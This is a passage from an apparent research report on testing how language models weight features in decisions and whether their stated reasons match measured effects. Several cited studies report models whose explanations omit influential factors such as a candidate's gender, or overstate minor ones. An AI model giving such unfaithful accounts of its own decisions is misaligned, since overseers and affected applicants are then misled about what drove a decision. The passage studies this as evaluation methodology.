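A model that always treats higher numbers as worse, whatever the examples show, would produce a slope of exactly zero, because Wu and Xiao used the same pairs of patients at every step. The accuracy figures suggest that the models did something like this. They ranked 34% to 36% of the twelve-field pairs wrongly without examples and 30% to 38% wrongly with 80 examples, and only Sonnet improved by more than two percentage points. But when the prompt stated the scoring rule and its weights, Sonnet made almost no errors in a six-field test, and its reliance on the proxies was exactly zero.

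The models may therefore be poor at working out weights from a long table of numbers, whatever the fields. The experiment switched only the proxies, so it can't show whether the models misjudged the clinical fields as badly. Either explanation would matter to a hospital, because reading high numbers as urgent favours whichever group has the higher numbers.

The examples had some effect. When Wu and Xiao raised the correlation between the proxies and the risk scores from 0 to 0.4 within the 80 examples, Sonnet's reliance rose by 12 points and the learner's by 2. The learner's reliance rose less because the other fields already accounted for most of that correlation. Sonnet may have responded to the raw correlation, although its reliance barely changed when the correlation rose by a similar amount in the main test.

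DeepSeek's 24-point effect also depends on pairs where its choice changed with the order of the patients. Among pairs that it answered the same way in both orders, the effect was only 2.7 points. But excluding the other pairs also removes some of the real effect. Suppose DeepSeek picks a patient in both orders when the proxies are high, but picks whoever comes first when the proxies are low. The high proxies raise that patient's chance of being picked from 50% to 100%, yet the restricted analysis excludes the pair.

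### Ordered labels and arbitrary codes

If the models treat high numbers as urgent, hiding the order of the values should reduce their reliance on worthless proxies. Wu and Xiao divided each worthless proxy into four bands and showed the bands either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions carried the same information, and the 80 examples used the same labels as the test pairs.

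| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Reliance was lower with codes in all four models, although DeepSeek's interval includes zero. GPT's result is also fragile because it averages two runs, and in one of them reliance was slightly higher with codes than with levels. Order can't fully explain Qwen's reliance, which was still 10 points with codes. A bank could run the same check on its income bands or credit tiers by replacing them with codes in both the examples and the test cases.

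### Real hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on records from American hospitals, asking it which of two discharged patients to phone first. They fitted a rule to recorded readmissions using nine fields, such as the number of emergency visits. The rule was a weak predictor, scoring a readmitted patient above one who wasn't readmitted only 60% of the time. The proxies for race were the patient's insurer and the source of the admission. Neither has a natural order, and the rule ignored both. To switch a patient's group, the researchers replaced both proxies with values typical of similar patients of the other race.

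Over 1,200 pairs, the switch changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points on average, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The learner's figure was 1.3 points, so the test found no excess. But the switch rarely changed the kind of insurer. The patient's payer indicator stayed the same in 1,158 of the pairs, so it couldn't have had much effect on the average.

Wu and Xiao ran a *positive control*, a test in which an effect should appear. They changed the insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, for one patient in every pair. They also altered the true rule and the example scores so that Medicaid predicted higher risk. The true rule's choices moved by 10.4 points and Sonnet's by 40.3, so Sonnet could use the insurer field but gave it far too much weight. Because the control changed the examples as well as the patients, it doesn't show how Sonnet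 would treat the same change of insurer when the insurer doesn't predict risk.

### Why accuracy did not reveal the errors

The models' accuracy was a poor guide to their reliance. In one version of the patient test, run without examples, the worthless proxies had names such as "community health index" and "occupation exposure score". DeepSeek ranked slightly fewer pairs wrongly than Sonnet (30.3% against 30.8%), but its reliance on the proxies was 15.7 points, compared with −1.0 for Sonnet.

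Accuracy can improve while a model's choices stay the same. Qwen's accuracy was about 15 points higher with strong proxies than with worthless ones. When Wu and Xiao scored its original choices against the new true ranking, their accuracy rose by 12 points. Qwen had already been relying on the proxies, and the correct answers had changed to match its choices more often.

The conflicting-reports experiment has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled which report was true. When that record was missing, only GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on the sources' past accuracy. The accuracy questions included the record, so they didn't test how the models weigh sources without it.

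Accuracy is still relevant, though. With examples, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked only 8.6% of six-field pairs wrongly, and its reliance on worthless proxies was 6.6 points. With twelve fields, these figures rose to 33.3% and 29.3 points. Across Sonnet's test conditions, the correlation between excess error and reliance was 0.26 after allowing for the number of fields, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.56, so there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one.

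### The European Court of Human Rights as the reference

Many organisations have no known rule and no set of examples with correct answers. They do have a record of what their own staff decided. Weller and Barkett fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and another to each language model's decisions on the same cases. They compared the two sets of weights, $a$ and $b$, by their *cosine similarity*:

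$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_f a_f b_f}{\sqrt{\sum_f a_f^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_f b_f^2}}$$

This measure is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional, 0 when they have nothing in common, and −1 when they are exact opposites. Doubling all of a model's weights doesn't change it, so differences in randomness between models matter less. But it also ignores the overall size of the weights, so a model that hardly responds to any feature could still score 1.

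Half of the cases were violations of the right to a fair trial. The similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 0.1 of zero. With 45 features, two unrelated sets of random weights would typically score about 0.15 above or below zero (1/√45), so these three models showed little detectable similarity to the court.

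Weller and Barkett then added the court's weights to the prompt, describing each feature as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court rose by 0.91 and Claude Haiku's by 0.68, while the models that already matched the court hardly changed. They also tried telling each model how its own weights differed from the court's and asking it to correct itself. This also raised Claude Haiku's similarity, but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's by 0.35.

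Across the ten models and three kinds of prompt, similarity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. Much of this correlation, which seems to contradict the patient study, follows from the design. Accuracy here means agreement with the court, so both measures compare a model with the same decisions. In the lens model equation, when the weighted sums predict both sets of decisions reasonably well, a better match between the weights raises achievement almost automatically. The 30 points are also not independent, because each model appears three times, and describing the court's weights to a poorly matched model should raise both measures. The result shows that accuracy can track similarity when the court supplies both the reference weights and the correct answers, but not that the court's weights were right.

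### What cosine similarity misses

Cosine similarity can be high even when the weights are in the wrong order. Suppose a bank gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 to income, savings and length of employment, while its model gives them 1, 2 and 3. The similarity is (3 + 4 + 3)/14, or 0.71, although the order is reversed. A model with three equal weights would score 0.93. Weights with the same signs always have a positive similarity, so a score of 0.7 may mean only that the model's weights have the right signs.

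The ordinary correlation between the two sets of weights is −1, which reflects this reversal. But the correlation depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. If the bank records short employment instead of long employment, the weights become 3, 2, −1 and 1, 2, −3. The correlation rises to 0.91 even though neither policy has changed, while the cosine stays at 0.71. The tester should therefore publish both sets of weights side by side, along with any single score.

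Cosine similarity also ignores correlations between the features. The lens model's matching index $G$, which includes them, is

$$G = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

when the features are on a common scale and $\Sigma$ holds the correlations between them. If the features are uncorrelated, $G$ equals the cosine. In the original loan example, $G$ was 0.8 because income and postcode usually agree, but the cosine is 0 because the correct rule and the model have no feature in common. $G$ shows how similarly the two policies treat the present applicants, and the cosine shows whether they use the same features.

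Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used $G$ to study how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German chat message. The reference was a regression that predicted the true author from 34 properties of the text. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, four of the five models in this analysis had a $G$ between −0.49 and −0.61, meaning that they tended to treat signs of one kind of author as signs of the other. Three of these four treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but in this collection the human messages contained more long words and adjectives. The AI messages came from models told to sound like friends in a group chat. The same weights might have worked on formal AI writing, because a reference policy, like a measured weight, is specific to a particular set of cases.

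### German credit data

Weller and Barkett's credit models had similar accuracies but very different approval rates. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and had an accuracy of 52.5%, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% and had an accuracy of 48.3%. The models' weights all had low similarity to the reference, ranging from −0.25 to 0.06.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Half of the 600 applicants were good risks, so a model that approved everyone, no one, or applicants at random would be right about half the time. We can therefore infer almost nothing from nearly equal accuracies at this level about whether the policies are similar. The models weren't deciding at random, since regressions on the applicants' features predicted their decisions well. But the study doesn't include what would be the more troubling case, two competent lenders with different policies.

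Errors in the data may explain some of the language models' poor accuracy. Weller and Barkett used the older version of the dataset, which has severe errors in its descriptions of the codes, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release. A regression can learn that borrowers in one category repay more often than those in another, whatever the categories are called, but a language model reads the descriptions. Wrong descriptions could have misled the models without affecting the regression's accuracy of 71.5%.

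Weller and Barkett describe the reference as the policy of the bank's credit officers, but according to the same documentation, the "good" and "bad" labels record whether borrowers complied with their contracts. The regression weights therefore show what predicted repayment among people who received loans in the 1970s, not how the officers decided whom to lend to. A tester who wants to use past decisions as a reference should check that the labels record those decisions rather than their outcomes.

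### When past decisions discriminate

If an organisation's staff discriminated, a model that closely matches their weights will discriminate too, so high similarity would be a fault. Weller and Barkett raise this objection and answer that the method has two uses. An organisation can use the comparison to bring the model closer to its past policy if that policy is legitimate. If the policy is contested, people can use the comparison as an audit to see how much weight the organisation and the model each give to protected attributes, and then decide whether that weight is acceptable.

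The answer works for the individual weights but not for the overall score. A model could reach a similarity of 0.9 by copying everything except the discrimination, or by copying the discrimination and getting something harmless wrong. The individual weights can help distinguish these cases. In the credit study, with each policy's full set of weights scaled to length 1, the reference gave 0.13 to being a foreign worker and 0.16 to a feature combining marital status and sex. The models began with averages of 0.11 and 0.08.

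When the prompt described the reference weights, the models' average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth. Weller and Barkett think the models may have resisted using protected attributes. The models may instead have followed the prompt, if it called these features weak indicators. The feature that combines sex and marital status does little to help decide between these explanations. Single men share a code with women who weren't single, so the feature's weight can't be read as a weight on sex.

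An organisation may want to keep most of its past policy but remove the discrimination. Deleting the protected attribute before fitting the regression can shift the discrimination onto a proxy. Suppose the bank's past officers deducted two points from every foreign worker's score and ignored where applicants lived. If 80% of applicants in one district are foreign workers, compared with 20% elsewhere, a regression without the foreign-worker column will give that district a weight of about −1.2 points (2 × 0.6). A model that penalised the district would then appear to match legitimate practice. The bank can avoid this by fitting the regression with the column included, setting that column's weight to zero, and comparing the model with the remaining weights.

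## Comparing stated weights and rankings with measured ones

A bank that has measured how much its loan model relies on income and postcode can ask the model how much it relies on each and compare the answer with the measurements. Agreement matters if staff use the model's explanations to monitor it. If a refusal depended on the postcode but the explanation gives "low income", a clerk will check the wrong field. But the result depends on how the tester words the request and how accurate the measured weights are. A model can also do well by naming whatever usually matters in lending, whether or not it mattered in its own decisions.

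### Ways of asking

The tester can ask for one feature, a ranking or a set of numbers, and should compare each with a different measurement.

| Request | Example of a reply | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The most important feature | "Income" | The main driver of the decision |
| A ranking | "1. Income, 2. Savings, 3. Age" | The features in order of their effect |
| Numerical weights | "Income 70, savings 20, age 10" | Contributions or importance shares |

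A reply that names a single feature is the easiest to score, but it leaves out the rest of the policy. Numerical replies contain the most information, provided that the tester specifies what the numbers refer to. In the earlier example of a loan model, postcode had more effect than income when incomes differed by £10,000 and less when they differed by £60,000, so "which matters more?" had no single answer. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by asking how much extra income would make up for a poor postcode.

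A question about what a model relies on can concern one decision or its general policy. In the earlier drug example, safety had the larger weight across the domain, but efficacy mattered most when one drug was two levels more effective, so "safety" would be the wrong answer for that choice even though it correctly describes the policy. Models can mix up the two even when the question is about one case. Freedman and Toni asked models to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute difference was in a choice between two options. If both options are equally safe, safety should score 0. In three of the eight model settings, the models scored such ties above 0 about 88% of the time. Their average score was about 0.3 for ties and about 0.6 for attributes that differed, so the scores probably reflected general importance as well as importance in that case.

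The tester also has to decide when to ask the model for its reason. If asked just after choosing, the model can pick a reason that fits the choice, while naming a reason first may change the choice. In a fresh conversation, the model sees only the case and can't tailor its reason to a choice, but an inconsistent model might have chosen differently this time. Whichever the tester uses, collecting some decisions without asking for reasons helps check whether the request itself changes the weights.

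Finally, the model can describe features in its own words or pick them from a list. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 prompts that asked for the three most important features, twelve with free wording and one with a fixed list. They repeated each request and measured the share of the three positions that changed. Compared with an otherwise matched free-wording prompt, the fixed list cut that share from 92.9% to 23.5% in a task about financial advisers and from 85.8% to 24.0% in a task about risky prompts. Much of that drop occurs because "age" and "the client's age" count as different answers when the wording is free. A list may also lead the model to pick features it would not have named on its own, and it prevents the model from naming any feature left off the list, such as the order of the options.

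Pawar and colleagues sought more careful explanations with four prompts that had the model build or check its ranking in stages, for example by imagining changed cases or criticising a draft. None of the prompts consistently brought the rankings closer to the measured effects.

### Scores and baselines

*Top-one agreement* is the share of decisions in which the model names the feature measured as the main driver. With four features, random naming scores 25%, but if income is the main driver of 70% of a model's decisions, answering "income" every time scores 70%. The tester should therefore report the score the model would get by always naming the feature with the largest weight.

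An outsider's guess is a harder baseline to beat. The outsider, a person or another model, is given the cases and the decisions but not the explanations, and guesses which feature mattered. If the outsider does as well as the model, the model's explanations could still be accurate, but they aren't evidence that the model has special access to how it decides.

For rankings, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the stated and measured rank of feature $i$, then for $n$ features without ties it is

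$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With three features, the sum of squared differences can only be 0, 2, 6 or 8, so a single correlation must be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Random rankings give these values with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. A perfect score on one explanation therefore means very little, and only averages are informative. The average over 100 random rankings has a standard error of about 0.07. A tester would expect an average of 0.35 if 35% of the explanations had exactly the right order and the rest were random.

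If two of the three features have equal measured effects, the correlation can also be 0 or about ±0.87. If all three effects are equal, there is no order to recover, so the tester has to leave the case out.

A rank correlation also ignores features the model doesn't cite. A model could cite its third, fourth and fifth strongest features in the right order and get a correlation of 1. Testers can count *omissions*, meaning explanations in which some uncited feature had a larger effect than one of the cited ones. The omission rate expected by chance depends heavily on the number of available features. A model that cites three of four features at random will omit a stronger one 75% of the time. With 18 features, only one of the 816 possible sets of three has no omission.

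### Accurate totals and inaccurate explanations

Suppose income is the main driver of 60% of a loan model's decisions and postcode of the other 40%. The model's explanations give income as the main driver 60% of the time and postcode 40% of the time, but the choice is random in each case. Although the overall percentages match, an explanation is right only when the actual and stated drivers are both income (0.6 × 0.6) or both postcode (0.4 × 0.4), which adds up to 52% of cases. That is the agreement expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is zero.

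A model that named income every time would be right more often, 60% of the time, but its totals would be badly wrong. Matching the totals is therefore different from explaining each case accurately. An auditor can use the totals to check whether postcode is a common reason for refusal, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a particular loan needs an accurate explanation of that case. The hotel audit's comparison of keyword counts with importance shares was a comparison of totals.

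### Naming the main driver of a choice

Freedman and Toni tested single decisions in detail. They asked each model to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes, and to name the most important attribute in the same one-line reply. They gave the model a broad aim, such as the best patient outcome over five years, and deliberately chose aims and attributes with no single correct answer. They then compared the attributes the models named with the main drivers from the regressions described earlier, using the 100 problems per theme they had kept for testing.

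The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named was the main driver only 61.0% of the time. The table shows averages across the three themes. "Separate scoring" refers to the scores from 0 to 1, which the researchers collected in a fresh conversation. They took the attribute with the highest score as the model's answer, ignoring ties.

| Model | Reasoning | Choices predicted | Named attribute was the main driver | Separate scoring found the main driver |
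|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Minimal | 87.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 85.5% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | Minimal | 82.6% | 47.8% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Low | 80.2% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 83.4% | 60.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 81.5% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Off | 77.1% | 56.3% | 62.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | On | 65.3% | 43.6% | 62.7% |

More reasoning went with better answers in three of the four model families. In Ministral, the two settings are separately trained versions, and the reasoning version's choices were also much harder to predict. Its low score may therefore come from poorly measured drivers as much as from poor explanations.

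The 80.4% and 61.0% figures have different upper limits, so the gap between them isn't a simple measure of how much less the models' words reveal than their choices do. The main driver always favours the option the regression predicts, so in the 19.6% of cases where the model chose the other option, an attribute that favours the model's choice can't be the main driver. A model that always named an advantage of the option it chose could therefore score at most 80.4%. Inconsistency also limits the score. Among a model's twelve answers to the same problem, two answers named the same attribute 62.4% of the time, so a predictor with one answer per problem could match at most 79% of them (√0.624).

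Guessing also does much better than 25%. Every pair in the test was a trade-off, and if all possible trade-off pairs are equally likely, an option is better than its rival on just one attribute 56% of the time, which makes that attribute the only sensible reason to choose it. Picking one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match the largest contribution towards that option between 59% and 77% of the time, depending on how strongly the models prefer options with more advantages. Allowing for the choices that the regression got wrong lowers this range to roughly 48% to 62%. The overall score of 61.0% is near the top of the lower range, so much of it could come from naming any advantage of the chosen option. GPT-5-mini's score of 78.2% is clearly above the range.

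Always naming the attribute with the largest weight is also a strong baseline. When Qwen3-14B chose policies without reasoning, the weights fitted to its choices made effectiveness the main driver in about 55% of all possible trade-off pairs, and the model's own answers about the main driver were right 70.3% of the time. When Ministral-3-14B chose software, always answering "reliability" would have been right about 52% of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.7% of the time.

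Some disagreements occur when two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. For this analysis, Freedman and Toni treated the attribute that contributed most towards the chosen option as the main driver, and sorted the cases by how far its contribution exceeded the next largest. The models named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the closest quarter and 11.0% in the clearest quarter. With separate scoring, the figures were 55.3% and 18.8%. The clearest quarter probably contains many cases where the chosen option had only one advantage, and a wrong answer in those cases means that the model named an attribute on which its choice was equal or worse.

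In the control versions, one attribute was irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border. Models named the irrelevant attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of their answers, which rules out random naming. But an outsider would also avoid naming a label's border as a reason to choose a drug, so the control doesn't show that the answers depend on how the model decided.

### Removing the named attribute and the measured one

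When the regression and the model's answer disagree, the regression could be wrong. To check this, Freedman and Toni changed the attributes in three of their model settings. They found 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one the regression identified as the driver, and removed each of the two in turn.

| Change to the prompt | Measured driver | Named attribute |
|---|---|---|
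| Attribute removed | 59.2% of choices changed | 36.0% of choices changed |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% of choices changed | 30.6% of choices changed |

The measured driver was therefore usually the better guide to what would change the decision. Some decisions would have changed without any edit, so the true effect of removing the named attribute may be small. Across the benchmark, two answers to the same problem disagreed 26.7% of the time, although that figure includes cases where the order of options and attributes changed. Noise is less likely to explain the gap of 23 to 29 points between the columns, because it should affect both.

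The edits also changed the stated reasons. In a separate six-attribute test about a hospital's defences against cyberattack, setting one attribute to medium for both options changed 9% to 24% of the choices and 17% to 43% of the attributes named as reasons. Freedman and Toni take this as a sign that reasons are less stable than choices, but some of these changes would be expected from faithful explanations. If the options no longer differ in safety, for example, a model that had named safety should name another attribute, even if its choice stays the same.

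The overall finding doesn't depend on the form of the regression. Agreement with the named attribute was 60.9% and 60.5% under the two more flexible fits. In the hospital test, where agreement was measured against the option each model chose, it was 64.4% for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B.

### Ranking three reasons

Pawar and colleagues tested rankings instead of single reasons, comparing them with each feature's necessity and sufficiency. In one task, a model matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to extract data. After each decision, the model ranked its three most important features from a fixed list. The researchers then estimated each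 feature's necessity and sufficiency, using three trials for each score.

Four of the eight models are the same model, GPT-5.4, with different amounts of reasoning. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Average over the eight | Adviser task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
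| Explanations that omit a more necessary feature | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Explanations that omit a more sufficient feature | 58.1% | 8.9% |

On average, the stated order therefore contains some information in both tasks, but the correlations differ widely between models and between measures. In the risk task, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini and 0.014 for Haiku. In the adviser task, Sonnet had the highest correlation with necessity, 0.571, but its correlation with sufficiency was only 0.273.

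Part of the shortfall comes from the prompt, which required a single ranking based on both whether changing a feature would change the outcome (necessity) and whether that feature alone would determine it (sufficiency). The rankings by necessity and by sufficiency agreed only weakly in the adviser task, so even the best possible single ranking would average only about 0.8 across the two measures. A tester who wants both would do better to ask for two rankings.

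The higher omission rates in the adviser task partly reflect its longer list. With 18 features, 15 are always uncited and might outscore the weakest of the three cited, while a risk prompt rarely has more than one uncited feature. Noise also raises the rates because the comparison uses the highest uncited score. Suppose changing any one of the 18 features had a 10% chance of altering the recommendation in each independent trial. With three trials per feature, about 98% of explanations would seem to omit a stronger feature, even though none is stronger. Pawar and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so their noise was probably much lower, but three trials per feature is still a small sample.

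The same selection makes the omissions look larger. In the adviser task, the strongest uncited feature had an average necessity of 0.698, almost as high as the first-ranked reason (0.731) and higher than the third (0.482). The three cited features averaged 0.584, and the three strongest uncited ones averaged 0.561. Because the uncited three were picked as the highest of 15 noisy scores, the true gap is probably wider. A tester can remove this bias by using one set of trials to find the strongest uncited features and a new set to measure them.

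Models that were better at choosing the right features were not always better at ordering them. As GPT-5.4's reasoning increased from none to high, its omissions under sufficiency fell from 76% to 40% in the adviser task and from 25% to 3% in the risk task. In the adviser task, the correlation between its stated order and necessity rose from 0.194 with no reasoning to 0.452 at medium, then fell to 0.353 at high. Opus omitted a more necessary feature less often than Sonnet (51% against 64%), but its order was much less accurate.

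### Citation frequency and necessity

The adviser task also shows that aggregate correlations can make explanations look much more accurate than they are individually. Across the 18 client features, how often the models cited a feature correlated at 0.903 with its average necessity and at 0.808 with its average sufficiency. Within single explanations, the correlation with necessity was only 0.349.

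The two figures also come from tasks of different difficulty. The higher one includes easy distinctions, such as whether a client's financial goals matter more than how the client heard about the service. The lower one covers only the three features the model cited, which usually all matter, and the model has to get their exact order right. So some of the gap would remain even if the models were equally good at both levels.

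A model could do well on the first measure by giving the same answer for every client. Financial goals, age and investible assets ranked high in both citations and measured effects, so citing those three every time would produce plausible totals without examining any client's case. The models did cite similar features for the same client, with an average overlap between two models of 0.676 on a scale from 0 to 1, and of 0.827 between the four versions of GPT-5.4. One model's explanation could therefore serve as an outsider's guess about another's decision. Pawar and colleagues did not compare such guesses with the models' own explanations, so it is unclear how far the models' rankings reflect their own decisions and how far they reflect common knowledge about choosing an adviser.

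In the risk task, even the totals were misleading. Across the eight types of risk, citation frequency had a correlation of 0.690 with necessity. Models cited attempts to bypass a system's safeguards more often than any other risk present in the prompt, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had larger effects on the score. A supervisor who relied on the citations would overestimate how much these bypass attempts affected the score.

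### Fitting a surface to the stated weights

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, use the stated weights in a different way. Their method, the Local Attribution Mapping Probe, changes the weights that a model reports and measures how its answer changes. Given a film review, for instance, the model returns the probability that the review is positive, a list of reasons and a weight for each reason. After condensing repeated lists into five reasons, the researchers alter the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same review, and ask for a new probability. They repeat this many times and fit

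$$p = \beta^\top w + \varepsilon$$

where $w$ holds the altered weights and $p$ is the new probability. Each coefficient in $\beta$ estimates how much the reported probability changes when the weight on one reason changes.

The alterations have to be large enough to stand out from the noise in the model's answers, but small enough for a straight line to fit. Chen and colleagues express the trade-off as

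$$\text{MSE}(\delta) = \frac{1}{36}\lVert H\rVert_F^2\,\delta^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\delta^d}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest alteration, $H$ describes the curvature of the surface, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, $n$ is the number of requests and $d$ is the number of reasons. The first term grows with the alterations and the second shrinks. The best $\delta$ is the one that minimises their sum, and the researchers discard any larger alterations.

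The study tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all now old, on film reviews, prompts that merely look harmful, and hate speech. The fitted lines explained between about 16% and 42% of the variance in the models' probabilities. They also predicted the probabilities for reworded texts better than a constant did. But for each reworded text, the model supplied both the probability and the new weights used to predict it. If the rewording makes a review warmer, both can shift together even if the named reasons did not determine the classification.

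The fit also describes only one text. Suppose a loan model follows a logistic curve. The slope of the curve at a probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so each feature's local effect is about 25 times larger for an applicant with a 50% chance of approval than for one with a 99% chance. A local fit around the second applicant would make income seem unimportant, even if income decides most applications. Averaging many local fits would not be simple, because the model may list different reasons for each text.

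More fundamentally, LAMP's main test changes a number that the model has attached to a reason and leaves the facts of the case the same. Part of the model's response may come from treating the new number as an instruction. A tester who wants to measure reliance on income, for example, still has to change the income in the case. Chen and colleagues describe the fit as showing which reported "dials" affect the output, and do not claim that it reveals the cause of the decision.

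### People's knowledge of their own weights

Psychologists had already made this comparison with people. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, concluded from the early studies that judges tend to overstate the weight they give to minor cues and understate their reliance on a few major ones. Later studies often also found that people had poor insight into their own judgments. In *Justice judgments*, 49 employees each rated the fairness of 56 performance appraisals from their own organisation. When they described how they judged, they showed only limited insight into the weights fitted to their ratings.

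In a recent set of experiments, people reported their weights much more accurately. Participants in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) made 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported the weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between participants' reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted an average of 0.44.

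Morris and colleagues attribute some of the earlier pessimism to the fitted weights. Most older studies assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, but only 40% of these participants did. The others used shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute. An accurate self-description can look mistaken if the tester fits the wrong kind of rule. The shortcuts also made some reports easy. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, and most of them only had to name it to score close to 1. Excluding the participants who used one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

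Morris and colleagues also tested how well other people could infer a participant's weights. They showed each new participant all the choices that one original participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they reported that person's weights. These observers' average correlations were lower than the original participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts them at about 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants therefore knew something about their weights that an attentive observer could not work out from the choices. But 0.63 is high for someone judging only from another person's choices, and without the observers for comparison, a correlation that high could have been mistaken for evidence of self-knowledge.

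People's descriptions of their own weights can look accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents chose between three schools described by seven attributes. Using the weights that parents stated instead of the weights fitted to their choices would have changed the predicted school in only 18% of 2,674 choices. But the parents' ratings of each attribute's importance had an average correlation of 0.40 with the fitted weights. Somewhat different weights often lead to the same choice, so a parent's stated weights can be imperfect and still predict the same schools.

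Recognizing one's own policy may be easier than describing it. In experiments such as those in Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), people successfully picked out their own policies from a set that included other people's. A tester could similarly show a language model ten sets of fitted weights, one of them its own, and ask which set matches its decisions. Random picking would be right 10% of the time. The tester would also need to ask other models the same question, because a model that picks the most sensible-looking set could find its own weights without knowing anything about itself. The fitted weights are still the standard for a correct answer, unless researchers have trained known weights into the model beforehand.

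## Comparing free-text explanations with measured effects

A model's reasons are easy to compare with measurements when they come from a fixed list of features, but most explanations people read are ordinary prose. A loan model may write that "the applicant's circumstances suggest a stable ability to repay", which could refer to income, employment or both. To compare such a sentence with measured effects, a tester has to identify the facts in the case, change each one realistically, and judge which ones the explanation presents as reasons. This would take too long by hand for thousands of explanations, so researchers usually give all three tasks to another language model, whose mistakes affect the results.

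Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a detailed method for comparing explanations with measured effects, which they introduced with a simple case. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and gave each candidate a few good qualities. Across 100 answers, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited traits and skills in about 84% of answers and age in about 67%, but never mentioned gender. The researchers wrote the question to provoke this result, so it shows that explanations can omit an influential factor but doesn't measure how often they do.

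### From a question to its concepts

Matton and colleagues compare *concepts*, pieces of information such as "the candidates' ages", regardless of how the text words them. For each question, GPT-4o listed the concepts in the description and sorted them into categories. It then rewrote the question once for each change to a concept. Some rewrites removed a concept so that readers could no longer tell its value. Others replaced it, usually by swapping details between two people. For medical questions, the researchers used only removals because they could not easily judge what a slightly different test result would imply.

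Each model under test answered the original question and every rewrite 50 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. GPT-4o then judged which concepts the explanations for answers to the original question presented as reasons. Concepts mentioned only to be dismissed did not count.

The researchers checked samples of this work by hand. In 15 questions from each of their two datasets, they found two with overlapping concepts, such as a patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit. They also checked 50 rewrites from each dataset and found errors in 10% of those for the medical questions and 6% of the others, such as leaving part of the information in place or changing a second concept. Each medical question had about ten rewrites, so if errors are independent, about two-thirds of those questions have at least one faulty rewrite. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to flag incoherent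 rewrites, it rarely flagged any and sometimes flagged good ones. They therefore checked the rewrites themselves for every question they discussed individually, but the averages may include some errors.

Another difficulty is deciding what else should change. If a job applicant's education changes, a realistic CV might also show different work experience. Matton and colleagues kept everything else the same, which measures the direct effect of education. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes test sets built from explicit causal models, in which changing one concept also changes the concepts that depend on it, which measures the total effect. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses one line of an application needs the direct effect.

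### Causal effects and implied effects

The *causal effect* of a concept is how far changing it moves the distribution of the model's answers. For a question $x$ and a concept $C$ it is

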